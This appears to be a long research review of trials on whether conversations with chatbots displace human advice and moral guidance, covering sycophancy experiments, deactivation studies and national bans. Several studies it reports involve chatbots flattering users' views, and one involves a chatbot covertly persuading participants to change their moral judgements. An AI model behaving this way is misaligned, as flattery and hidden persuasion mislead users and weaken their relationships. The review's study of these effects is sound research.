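Early findings about chatbots could fade too, as users learn when to consult them and developers change how they respond. But the internet became more sociable as more people joined it, and more people using chatbots doesn't add anyone to a private conversation with one. There is also a hint that the effects of AI may build up over time. When Zhao and colleagues had ChatGPT users give up AI, loneliness fell more among people who had had their accounts longer, while their usual daily time with AI made no difference.

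The 2002 averages also hid differences between groups. Heavier internet use was associated with better outcomes for extraverts and people with plenty of social support, but with worse outcomes for introverts and people with little support. If AI followed the same pattern, someone with a wise sister might use AI to prepare for talking to her, while someone without close friends might withdraw further. In the Guangzhou survey, however, AI companionship was associated with the largest reduction in loneliness among people with the weakest human ties.

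## Assigning people at random to talk with AI

Several teams have now randomly assigned hundreds or thousands of people to talk with particular chatbots for up to four weeks, which avoids the main weakness of panel studies. These trials suggest that personal conversations with AI can change whom people say they would turn to for advice, but they have not shown that people then spend less time with each other.

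### Choices that shape the result

To test whether asking a chatbot about the care home makes the daughter less likely to talk to her sister, researchers would have to decide what participants discuss with AI and for how long, what the comparison group does instead, and what to measure afterwards.

Many trials assign a topic or offer a list of topics, because participants might not raise moral questions on their own. This makes displacement harder to detect. Someone assigned to chat about forgiveness may not have planned to discuss it with anyone, in which case the chat replaces no conversation. Such a trial can still show whether talking to AI changes how participants handle their next real problem, but it can't measure the displacement rate.

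The comparison group determines what the trial measures. Comparing chatbot users with people who get no chatbot shows the effect of AI as a whole. Comparing two chatbots shows only the effect of whatever differs between them, such as sycophancy. Comparing a chatbot with a person shows what someone gives up by choosing AI over a willing human. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) made this last comparison in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* and found, according to 404 Media, that texting a random stranger reduced loneliness more than talking to a supportive chatbot.

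A group without an assigned chatbot will usually still contain AI users. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* that 47% of their participants already used ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week. Unless researchers ask the comparison group to stop using AI, they are measuring the effect of extra AI use on people who already use it.

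Researchers can measure what people prefer, how satisfied they are with their relationships, or what they do. Preferences are the easiest to ask about, but they may not predict behaviour. The daughter might say she would rather ask a chatbot about the care home, but still discuss it with her sister because her sister rings every Sunday.

### Five studies of an agreeable chatbot

Ibrahim and colleagues ran five studies of how sycophantic AI affects people's closest relationships. They used GPT-4o throughout and changed how it responded to users' views. The sycophantic version agreed with users and supported their reasoning. The neutral version's replies went through a second step that removed any affirming language.

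In the first study, 228 participants each described a personal problem and were randomly assigned to rate the support they would want from either someone close to them or a chatbot. They wanted much more understanding and care from people than from a chatbot (a difference of 0.77 standard deviations), and more recognition of their strengths (0.64). There was no clear difference in how much they wanted practical advice or new perspectives.

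In the second study, 391 people discussed a problem with one of the two chatbots. Those who had the sycophantic version rated it higher for understanding and care (0.54) and for recognition of their strengths (0.73), but not for practical advice. The sycophantic chatbot was therefore rated better at the kinds of support that people in the first study had mainly wanted from friends and family.

In the third study, 592 participants named someone they would normally go to with their problem, then discussed the problem with a chatbot. Those who talked with the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand them than those who talked with the neutral one (0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (0.27). The study ended there, so it doesn't show whether fewer of them went on to talk to the person they had named.

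The fourth study lasted three weeks and involved 1,364 US adults. The researchers randomly assigned them to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations on topics they picked from a list of 16. Each topic involved a choice that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. Many of these choices raise moral questions, so the study is more relevant to moral guidance than most trials of this length.

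Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. They still favored friends and family, but by 0.37 points less in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale (effect size 0.33). The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 (effect size 0.26). Ibrahim and colleagues calculated both effect sizes from each person's average over the three weeks. Averages vary less than single answers, so the same difference in points would produce a smaller effect size in a study that asked only once.

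The researchers detected no difference in how much time the two groups spent with other people, which fits the idea that AI can raise people's standards without reducing contact. Participants felt better understood by people than by AI, by 0.56 points with the neutral chatbot but only 0.13 points with the sycophantic one. A statistical analysis linked about 41% of the drop in satisfaction to this narrower gap. That link is less certain than the drop itself, because the study randomly assigned the chatbots but not how well understood participants felt. The effects on the study's main outcomes were no larger for participants with weaker social ties.

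All of these results compare one chatbot with another, so they don't show how either compares with no chatbot. If people with no chatbot would have averaged 5.70 for social satisfaction, the neutral chatbot made no difference and the sycophantic one lowered satisfaction. If they would have averaged 5.51, the sycophantic chatbot made no difference and the neutral one raised satisfaction, perhaps by getting users to consider other people's views. If they would have averaged 5.90, both chatbots lowered satisfaction.

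The group with no chatbot could help decide between these possibilities, but the main paper doesn't compare the other groups with it. This group completed only the first and last surveys, so it has no weekly answers to compare. Its members also had no task between the surveys and could keep using AI as usual.

In the fifth study, 500 people briefly tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. If people choose this way outside the laboratory, offering them a less agreeable chatbot may not protect their relationships.

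### Whom people would rather ask afterwards

Fang's team, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The team randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. It also randomly assigned them to choose their own topics or to receive a daily prompt, which was either personal, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for, or impersonal, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

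In the first and last surveys of this trial, participants said whether they would rather talk to a person or to AI about personal issues. Shi and colleagues later analysed their answers. Among those assigned personal topics, preference for people fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who chose their own topics, preference for people fell by 5.4% and preference for AI rose by 9.5%. Neither preference changed much among those assigned impersonal topics.

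The paper does not give a scale for these figures or specify whether they are percentages or percentage points. If preference for people began at 70 on a 100-point scale, a fall of 10.3 percentage points would take it to 59.7, while a fall of 10.3% would take it to 62.8. Either would be a noticeable change after about five minutes a day.

The result is more convincing because the impersonal group also talked to ChatGPT for a month and grew used to it, yet its members' preferences barely changed. Something about discussing personal matters seems to have caused the change, although Shi and colleagues report no formal test of the difference between the groups. They see the result as evidence of path dependence. It shows the first step, a change in preference after good experiences with AI, but not whether participants went on to confide in AI more and in people less.

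The change in preference did not bring greater dependence. Fang and colleagues found that participants assigned personal topics were slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those who chose their own topics, after adjusting for time spent, although they were slightly lonelier. Someone might come to prefer asking AI about a quarrel with her husband without feeling distressed when the chatbot is unavailable. A company that monitored its users only for signs of dependence could miss this change in preference.

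A shorter trial from Google DeepMind suggests that the design of the chatbot matters too. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. The topics included setting boundaries and repairing strained relationships, which often raise questions about what people owe each other. One version of the chatbot had no information about the user, another had access to the earlier conversations, and a third had a summary of a long questionnaire the user had filled in before the trial.

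Before and after the five days, participants rated how comfortable they would be asking a chatbot, an acquaintance, a friend or an expert for advice. By the end they were most comfortable with the chatbot. The researchers report that comfort with all three kinds of human adviser fell among users of the first two versions. Comfort with friends and experts held steady among users of the questionnaire version.

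No group went without AI, so the falls could have other causes. For example, answering daily questions about difficult relationships might discourage people from asking anyone. The difference between versions is stronger evidence because participants were randomly assigned to them. Users of the questionnaire version were more comfortable asking experts than users of the version without personal information (by 0.29 standard deviations). The difference for friends was similar (0.25) but not statistically significant.

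Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot drawing on a file of personal facts seems more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a human adviser. But participants felt about equally close to all three versions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Researchers should replicate the result before anyone designs a chatbot based on it.

### Loneliness and time with other people

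On average, participants in Fang's trial socialised slightly less by the end of the month, but they were also slightly less lonely. Every group had a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether AI or something else, such as the holidays or the season, caused either change.

Participants who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and socialised less than those who used it briefly, even after adjusting for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. But the trial did not randomly assign how long people chatted, which ranged from an average of 1 minute a day to nearly 28, so this comparison, like one from a panel study, can't establish that longer use caused the difference.

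At the same level of use, people assigned to the text chatbot were slightly lonelier than those assigned to either voice version. Yet the text version encouraged people more to seek company, reminding them of the value of human connection in about 23% of its messages. This doesn't show that such reminders fail, because the versions differed in many other ways. For example, text users told the chatbot more about themselves.

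Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied more precisely how much a model acts as if it wants a relationship with its user, for example by joking, claiming experiences of its own and showing interest in the user's life. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to this behaviour, called a steering vector, and added or subtracted different amounts of it to make five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm.

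More than 2,000 UK adults talked to one of these versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either emotional and personal matters or British political debates. Participants found relationship-seeking versions more engaging at first, by 11 points out of 100, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. They never found these versions more helpful. Even so, those who used them were sadder when conversations ended and more interested in having an AI companion in future.

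What participants discussed affected their reliance on the chatbot more than its relationship-seeking behaviour did. Kirk's team measured reliance by asking whether participants wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, acted on its advice or used information it had given them. Discussing personal matters instead of politics raised reliance by 8.6 points out of 100, and the gap widened over the month. Relationship-seeking behaviour raised it by 2.7 points. If moral guidance works similarly, a chatbot with a plain, professional manner could still become a regular adviser.

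About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as a possible sign of dependence. They estimated that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one, or for every 11 if they also discussed personal matters. These are early signs in a general population, since "wanting" here mostly means feeling sad when a conversation ends.

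None of this detectably affected participants' social health, a combined measure of loneliness and connection with friends and relatives. Social health was 0.04 standard deviations better with the relationship-seeking versions than with the colder ones, and the data were consistent with a difference anywhere from −0.02 to 0.10. This is good evidence against a sizeable harm from warmth over four weeks, but not evidence that AI itself is harmless, because both groups talked to AI every weekday. Kirk and colleagues also followed about 1,500 people who had only one conversation, but they did not randomly assign people to that study or the longer one.

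Guingrich and Graziano (2025) did include a comparison group without a chatbot. They assigned 183 people to either chat with an AI companion or play word games for 21 days, and found no significant effect on social health. But a trial this small can easily miss a modest effect. As a rule of thumb, researchers need about 16 ÷ (effect size)² people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference. With about 90 people per group, they could reliably detect only effects of roughly 0.42 or more, which is larger than the 0.26 drop in satisfaction that Ibrahim's team found.

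### Apologies, moral judgements and following advice

Some trials measure moral attitudes directly, although most involve only brief use of AI. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants on conflicts between people. Some participants imagined themselves in a written scenario, and others discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Participants were randomly assigned a sycophantic or non-sycophantic AI. In one example, a user had decided not to invite a sibling. The sycophantic AI supported the decision and praised how the user had handled it, while the other called the exclusion unjustified and asked the user to consider the sibling's point of view.

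Sycophantic replies made people 25% more convinced that they were right in the live conversations and 43% to 62% more in the imagined scenarios, according to The Decoder. People who received these replies were also 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or help resolve the conflict. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received non-sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones.

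Whether two people stay close can depend on an apology, so this is some of the most direct evidence that moral advice from AI could damage a relationship, even without displacing it. But the letters do not show what people did about their conflicts afterwards. Myra Cheng, the study's lead author, told Stanford University that she worried people would lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations, but a single conversation is too short to test that.

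These experiments also compared one chatbot with another, and the non-sycophantic one could disagree with users. If 60% of people would apologise without consulting AI, the sycophantic replies would have prevented 10 apologies per 100 people, and the critical ones would have produced 15 more. AI could help as many relationships as it harmed, depending on which kind of reply people usually get.

Another experiment by Ibrahim's team fits this reading. In it, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two teams measured different outcomes, but their comparison groups may also explain why their results differ. Agreement from AI may do little harm compared with a neutral reply, but look much worse compared with a reply that defends the other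 person.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether AI can deliberately change people's moral judgements. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 young adults rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. Each participant then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that avoided the moral question.

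The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency when someone had rated an act above 5, and for strictness when they had rated it below 5. Where it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and was 6.8 two weeks later. Where it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later, although only 26 people had any such cases. Ratings of the other four cases stayed about the same. Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing, so they had probably not noticed the attempt to persuade them.

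The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, so some of the change could have been regression to the mean, which would have happened without the chatbot. For example, someone who would usually rate an act 4 might carelessly rate it 3 the first time and then 4 the next. The comparison cases are a weak check on this because their average was already close to the middle, so high ratings drifting down and low ratings drifting up would have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report that further analysis ruled out this explanation.

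The paper's title claims more than the experiment shows. Participants changed their ratings of particular cases, which falls short of changing their values, and their views on punishment did not change consistently. The researchers had also told the chatbot to persuade people, which ordinary chatbots don't try to do when someone asks for advice. The experiment does suggest why it matters whether people also discuss moral questions with other people. A friend might have questioned the new view during those two weeks, but the study did not record whether participants talked to anyone.

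People seem to act on AI advice outside the laboratory. Luettgau and colleagues (2025), at the UK AI Security Institute, studied adults who had talked to AI for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. Participants reported acting on the advice, but were no happier or mentally healthier as a result. A chatbot's advice about a quarrel could therefore affect someone other than the user. Following that advice isn't displacement, though, since the user can check it with a friend first.

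However, people do not follow moral advice from AI blindly. Akbulut's team cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues (2026) that varied how well an AI system justified its advice. When the reasons were bad, few participants took the advice. That is reassuring about careless advice but less reassuring about sycophantic chatbots, which can give good reasons for whatever the user already wants to do.

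### Why preferences change more than social lives

| Trial | Groups compared | Exposure | What differed or changed | No clear effect on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues, fourth study | Sycophantic and neutral AI | 12 conversations in 3 weeks | Preferred adviser, social satisfaction | Time with others |
| Fang and colleagues, with later analysis by Shi and colleagues | Topics, and text or voice | About 2.5 hours in 4 weeks | Preferred adviser, loneliness (slightly) | Contact with others, when topics are compared |
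| Akbulut and colleagues | Two kinds of personalised AI and one non-personalised AI | 75 to 100 minutes in 5 days | Comfort asking experts | Closeness to the AI |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warmer and colder AI, personal and political topics | About 2 to 3 hours in 4 weeks | Attachment, reliance | Social health, when warmer and colder AI are compared |
| Guingrich and Graziano | AI companion and word games | 21 days | No overall effect | Social health |
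| *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* | Sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI | One sitting | Willingness to apologise | Not applicable |

Attitudes towards advisers changed in several of these trials, while contact with other people and social health did not clearly change. One reason may be that attitudes change first. A woman who has had 12 good conversations with a chatbot can report a new preference straight away. But she will only act on it when she next has a problem she would have taken to a friend, and that may not happen during a three-week trial.

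Participants in the month-long trials also spent only two or three hours in total talking to their assigned chatbot. Someone facing a divorce might spend that long in a weekend. Heavier use could have larger effects, but people might also tire of the chatbot, as Kirk's participants tired of the warmer versions.

A trial that compares two chatbots can miss a loss that both of them cause. If sycophantic and neutral AI each replaced one conversation with a friend every month, both groups would lose the same number and the trial would show no difference. This may partly explain why Ibrahim's team detected no change in time with others, while Zhao and colleagues, who took AI away from existing users, found that people then socialised more.

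Total social time is also a poor measure of whether people discuss moral questions with each other. Suppose people spend an average of 10 hours a week with others, with a standard deviation of 8 hours, and AI replaces one 20-minute talk a week. The loss is about 0.04 standard deviations, and by the rule of thumb above, detecting it would take more than 9,000 people in each group. If researchers instead count conversations about moral problems, they could need far fewer people. Suppose people have two of these a month on average, with a standard deviation of two, and AI replaces one every other month. The effect size is then 0.25, which about 260 people in each group would be enough to detect. The existing trials could have missed this kind of displacement even if it was common.

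### A trial of moral guidance

To study moral guidance, researchers could contact a large group of people every week and enrol those who reported a moral decision that troubled them, such as whether to tell a friend about her husband's affair. Before assigning participants at random, they would ask each one whom they could talk to about the decision. AI could displace a conversation only for those who named someone. For the others, researchers could see whether AI helped them find someone or made them less likely to look.

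Participants would then be randomly assigned to get a chatbot, a conversation with a trained volunteer, or nothing extra. The volunteer group would help separate the effect of AI from the effect of talking to anyone at all, because someone who has already talked a problem through with a kind stranger may also feel less need to call her sister.

A week later, researchers would ask whether participants had discussed the decision with anyone they knew. Suppose 70% of people in the group with nothing extra had done so, and the chatbot reduced this to 60%. When the outcome is a percentage, the number needed in each group is about

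16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ (difference)²

where p is the average of the two shares. Here that gives 16 × 0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 0.10², or about 364 people.

In practice the trial would need to be larger, because some people offered a chatbot would ignore it and some people in the comparison group would use their own. Suppose 80% of the first group and 40% of the second asked AI about their decision. The offer would then have changed whether people asked AI in only 40 cases out of every 100. If asking the chatbot made each of those people 10 percentage points less likely to talk to someone, the two groups would differ by only 4 points, and detecting that would take about 2,200 people in each group. Dividing the 4 points by 0.40 would then give the effect on people who used AI because of the offer, provided the offer had no effect except through their use of AI.

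The trial would also need to last long enough for participants to face a second decision. If the chatbot group went to AI first for that decision, even after their free access had ended, that would be much stronger evidence of path dependence than a change in stated preference. Six months might be long enough for people who face a hard moral question every month or two, but too short for people who face one a year.

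With participants' permission, researchers could contact the people the participants had named at the start. A participant's sister, for example, could report whether she had heard about the decision, whether she had offered help and whether she had since brought up a problem of her own. Her answers would also help check the participant's account, since the participant might remember a quick text message as a proper conversation.

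## Taking AI away from people who already use it

Trials that give people a chatbot are running short of participants who don't already use one, and Zhao and colleagues expect non-users to become even harder to find. When participants are already regular users, as many in Fang's trial were, researchers can measure only the effect of slightly more use. Trials with non-users show how people react to a new tool. Neither kind of trial shows how long-term use has changed people's habits.

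A deactivation experiment takes AI away from some regular users and compares them with similar users who keep it. If the people who lose their chatbots start calling friends and family more and the others do not, AI was probably displacing some of those calls. Dora Zhao, a Stanford doctoral student, led a 2026 experiment of this kind. Her team chose this approach because AI assistants were already common and they wanted to study "the effects of sustained usage", according to *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026).

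However, removing AI doesn't simply reverse the effects of introducing it. An experiment can underestimate displacement because two weeks may be too short to undo lasting changes. It can also overestimate displacement, because people who suddenly lose a tool may have to ask a colleague, whereas someone who never had the tool might know how to find the answer alone.

### How the ChatGPT experiment worked

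Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 US ChatGPT users on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. To qualify, people had to use ChatGPT as their main assistant for at least 15 minutes a day, to have used it for at least a month, and to browse mainly in Chrome. They also had to accept $40 a week to give up AI, which probably excluded some of the people who depend on AI most. The team invited 1,250 people, and 625 took part between May and July 2026.

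The researchers grouped participants by how heavily they used ChatGPT and how long ago they had opened their account, then randomly assigned people within each group. This kept heavy users from ending up mostly on one side of the experiment by chance. They offered 306 people an $80 bonus to avoid AI assistants for 14 days. They offered the other 319, the control group, the same daily rate of $5.71 to abstain for one day.

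The control group also gives up AI. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), who used a similar arrangement in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, explain that everyone then sees themselves as part of a study about giving something up. People in the control group therefore have less reason to slant their answers or quit, and any effect of the switching-off itself applies to both groups.

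To enforce the break, the researchers had participants install a Chrome extension that blocked 36 AI sites. The extension also checked their ChatGPT accounts, which list recent conversations from every device, for messages sent during the break. Participants could still have used a different assistant on a phone without being detected, so the researchers also asked them whether they had cheated. Among those who finished, 81% of the 14-day group and 92% of the control group had kept to their break completely.

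Participants answered five surveys between the start of the study and the end of the break, and a last one two weeks after the break. They also filled in 11 short daily surveys about their mood, how many people they had interacted with, and how long they had spent socialising and working.

### What changed in two weeks

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the control group. On a scale from 20 to 80 with a standard deviation of 10, that is one point.

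| Outcome | Difference between the 14-day group and the control group (standard deviations) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the break | −0.10 | Yes |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | Yes |
| Daily social interactions | +0.15 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No |
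| Time spent socialising, averaged over the break | +0.13 | No |
| Time spent working | −0.05 | No |

Mood and general well-being did not change significantly either. Working time hardly changed, so participants do not seem to have made time for other people by working less.

The average increase in socialising time over the two weeks could have been chance, although Zhao and colleagues' summary lists socialising time among the things that rose significantly. The trend was significant, with the gap between the groups widening by 0.024 standard deviations a day. If it widened steadily, the average and the trend together imply almost no gap on the first day and nearly 0.3 standard deviations on the last. If daily socialising had a standard deviation of two hours, the gap on the last day would be about half an hour. The gap may have grown slowly because people needed time to get back into the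 habit of asking others, or because friends needed a few days' notice. The trend could also reflect which people were still answering the daily surveys in the second week.

The 0.10 drop in loneliness is an average over the whole break, while the 0.16 drop at the follow-up comes from a single survey of the 442 people who answered it, so the larger figure does not show that the effect kept growing. Still, I would not have expected the drop to last. If AI had been crowding out conversations and people then went back to it, their loneliness should have risen again. Perhaps they didn't go back fully. The 14-day group reported using AI less than the control group did, although usage data shared by 326 participants showed no significant difference between the groups. Or they may have revived contacts that outlasted the break, in which case path dependence favoured human ties.

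### What participants said they did instead

At the end of the break, the researchers asked the 14-day group how their social interactions had changed and used a language model to sort the replies. People described little or no change in 42.3% of the replies, improvement in 41.5%, and worse or mixed interactions in 8.8%. In 18.8%, they said they had sought out more contact, for example by staying longer in conversations.

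Only 7.7% of the replies, or about 20 people if everyone who finished the break replied, described turning to others for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. For example, participants asked relatives for recipes and thought up ideas with colleagues. These accounts are the study's most direct evidence of displacement, but 7.7% isn't a displacement rate, because it counts people rather than questions. It may also understate how many participants turned to others, since someone could easily answer a general question about their social life without mentioning that they had asked a relative for a recipe.

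Other replies pointed to causes that have little to do with advice. In 9.2%, people said that spending less time on their devices gave them free time or fewer distractions, and in 8.5% they said they felt more present or genuine in conversation. A break from any absorbing app might have done the same. People who socialised more after one week, or enjoyed it more, also tended to be less lonely at the end, and enjoyment accounted for more of the drop in loneliness than time spent socialising did. But this part of the explanation is only suggestive, because the researchers had assigned people to give up AI, not to socialise more or enjoy it more.

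A much smaller study, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), shows why some people don't turn to others even when AI is unavailable. Ten South Korean workers and students kept diaries during four working days without language models. One student avoided asking people because he feared being called a "finger prince", slang for someone who bothers others with questions he could easily look up. When he had to ask, he found people more helpful than AI, as did one other participant. Some participants dropped tasks or put them off until they could use AI again.

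Putting off a question matters more for moral questions than for recipes. If the daughter can wait two weeks to decide about the care home, she may save her question until she can use the chatbot again. A two-week experiment would then record no extra call to her sister, even if she would have called had she lost the chatbot permanently.

### Dropout, money and a small effect

The most serious weakness of the ChatGPT experiment is uneven dropout. In the 14-day group, 85.9% of people completed the survey at the end of the break, compared with 74.3% of the control group, who expected much less money. If different kinds of people leave each group, the two groups are no longer comparable.

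Suppose giving up AI has no effect on loneliness. Of every 100 people in each group, 74 would finish in either group, 12 would finish only for the larger bonus, and 14 would drop out regardless. The 12 make up about 14% of the finishers in the 14-day group (12 of 86) and none in the control group. To produce a false difference of one point on the 20-to-80 scale, the loneliness of these 12 would have to fall about 7 points more than everyone else's, because 14% of 7 is roughly 1. That is a lot for two weeks, so dropout alone probably did not create the whole effect. But if their loneliness fell one point more, it would create a false difference of 0.14 points, and subtracting that from the result would be about enough to make it statistically insignificant.

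Zhao and colleagues used the answers people had given before dropping out. As a check, they gave extra weight to finishers who resembled the dropouts, and the estimates stayed similar. These methods can only adjust for differences that the surveys recorded, and not for something like a new relationship that made someone both less lonely and too busy to answer.

The payments could also have affected the answers directly. Someone who followed every instruction could earn $102.25 in the 14-day group and $27.96 in the control group. Expecting an extra $74 might cheer people up or encourage them to go out for dinner. Better mood is a weak explanation, though, because mood did not significantly improve.

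All the social outcomes are self-reported, and participants knew whether they had gone two weeks without ChatGPT, so their expectations could have influenced their answers. The lack of a reported improvement in mood slightly reduces this concern, because people who simply wanted to say that the break did them good would probably have reported better moods too. But someone who already believed that AI isolates people might have noticed, or remembered, only the social benefits.

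The team had preregistered a plan to compare the surveys at the start and end of the break, but its main analysis used every survey in between and adjusted for demographic characteristics. Such changes can let researchers choose the version that gives the result they hoped for. Here the changes seem to have mattered little, since a check close to the original plan gave estimates of similar size and direction, as did an analysis without the demographic adjustment.

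Sample size is a more serious concern. The researchers recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.3, three times the drop in loneliness they found. By the usual rule of thumb, a simple trial needs about 1,600 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.10, though it needs fewer if it surveys the same people repeatedly. In *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) registered a French trial that adds daily AI conversations, and planned for 8,000 people to finish it, enough to detect an effect of 0.06.

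Significant results from small samples also tend to overstate the true effect. In the ChatGPT experiment, the drop in loneliness had to be almost 0.09 to count as significant. If the true effect were 0.05, any significant result in the expected direction would overstate it by at least 70%. The true effect could therefore be well below 0.10. The rise in contact with other people is somewhat more convincing because two separate measures, one from the main surveys and one from the daily surveys, increased significantly. But both came from the same participants, so uneven dropout could have affected both.

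OpenAI funded the payments to participants but had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish.

### From recipes to moral questions

Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84.4% of participants, and a fifth of all participants had never used AI for social purposes. Only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

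A rough calculation shows that little of the effect can have come from moral questions. Suppose someone normally has 50 conversations with ChatGPT in two weeks. If 3.2% of them concern relationships or personal reflection, that is between one and two conversations. At a displacement rate of 25 per 100, taking ChatGPT away would lead to 0.4 more conversations with another person in that time, or about one every five weeks. That is far too few to explain why participants had more social interactions each day. Most of the increase probably came from questions about recipes and work problems, and from time away from screens.

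The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence about practical questions but weak evidence about moral ones. People who lose access to AI might take moral questions to other people less readily than practical ones, because telling a friend about an affair is harder than asking her how long to roast a chicken. The moral conversations they do have might also matter more, which a count of interactions would not show.

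But people can lose moral guidance from others without asking AI a moral question, because they often confide in whoever they are already talking to. A woman who asks a colleague for help with a spreadsheet may end up telling him over lunch that she is thinking of leaving her husband. If ChatGPT fixes the spreadsheet, that lunch may not happen, and she may have one fewer person to turn to when she needs advice. Researchers could separate this loss from the loss caused by taking personal questions to AI. They could block all AI use for one group and only personal questions for another, then ask both groups whom they had confided in.

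### What Facebook and Instagram breaks add

Deactivation experiments on social media came earlier and have been much larger. Allcott and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US presidential election. They offered 27% of these users $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for one. Meta, which owns both platforms, deactivated the accounts. Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041, which was not significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

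A study of 625 people couldn't detect effects that small. In the ChatGPT experiment, mood at follow-up was 0.076 standard deviations better in the 14-day group. This difference was larger than the one for Facebook, but with so few people it could easily have been chance. Giving up AI may therefore have affected mood even though the experiment found no significant change.

The social media study also gives a reason to be wary of people's own reports of how they spend their free time. Among participants who let the researchers track their phones, those who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it, but only 9 fewer minutes on apps overall. Those who left Instagram moved all of the freed time to other apps. An earlier Facebook experiment by some of the same researchers found a larger shift to time offline, but it relied on people's own estimates. Participants in the ChatGPT experiment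 may have overestimated their socialising in the same way. Researchers could check this with call records or phone tracking.

Losing access to AI may still affect people differently from leaving social media. Friends use Facebook to exchange messages and news, so leaving it removes some human contact while also freeing time for more. Losing a private chat with an AI assistant removes no human contact, and the person still has to get answers elsewhere, perhaps from other people.

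Allcott and colleagues also analysed their data with the usual non-experimental methods, as if they had never assigned anyone to leave. The results differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions. Researchers who run panel studies of AI often assume they know the direction of the bias, and this finding suggests they may be wrong.

Their results are also limited because fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study, and those who left the platform did so while most of their friends stayed. The effects could be quite different if everyone left together. A study of taking AI away would have the same second limit, since the daughter would give up her chatbot while her sister kept hers.

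### Bans, outages and withdrawn models

A national ban also takes AI away from the sister. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023 over privacy concerns. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) used the ban to study 88,022 programmers on GitHub, a site where people write software together, and compared changes in Italy with changes in France and Portugal.

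Italian programmers produced 6.4% less when a ban cut off their access to ChatGPT. When access returned, they reviewed and discussed each other's work 9.6% more, whereas these activities should have fallen if AI had been displacing contact between them. Bonabi and colleagues see this as AI helping people learn from each other, perhaps because it helps programmers understand unfamiliar code well enough to comment on it. But the increase could also have come from programmers having more code to review or using ChatGPT to draft comments. ChatGPT had been available for only about four months before the ban, which left little time for programmers to lose the habit of asking colleagues.

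Code review is very different from a conversation about a dying parent, and other research on the ban is even less related to such conversations. WashU's *A cautionary tale* (2023) describes a study of how the ban affected the stock market value of Italian companies. Neither study measured whether Italians talked more with friends or family that month.

Studies of ChatGPT's launch, which gave people access to AI instead of taking it away, have found mixed results. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found no fall in the number of posts in factual-question communities, and its estimate rules out a drop of more than 3.4%. But it also cites a 2025 study by Gao and Hahn that reported an 8.3% fall in Reddit's advice communities, which are closer to moral guidance. Even in those communities, the people who would have answered were mostly strangers to the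 people asking.

Outages are more frequent than bans but usually too short to be much use as evidence. In November 2025, a failure at the internet company Cloudflare cut off ChatGPT and many other services. Oh and colleagues note that news coverage focused on disrupted work. In an outage like this, the daughter could wait until the chatbot was working again. If she rang her sister that evening, it might be because another site she wanted was also down.

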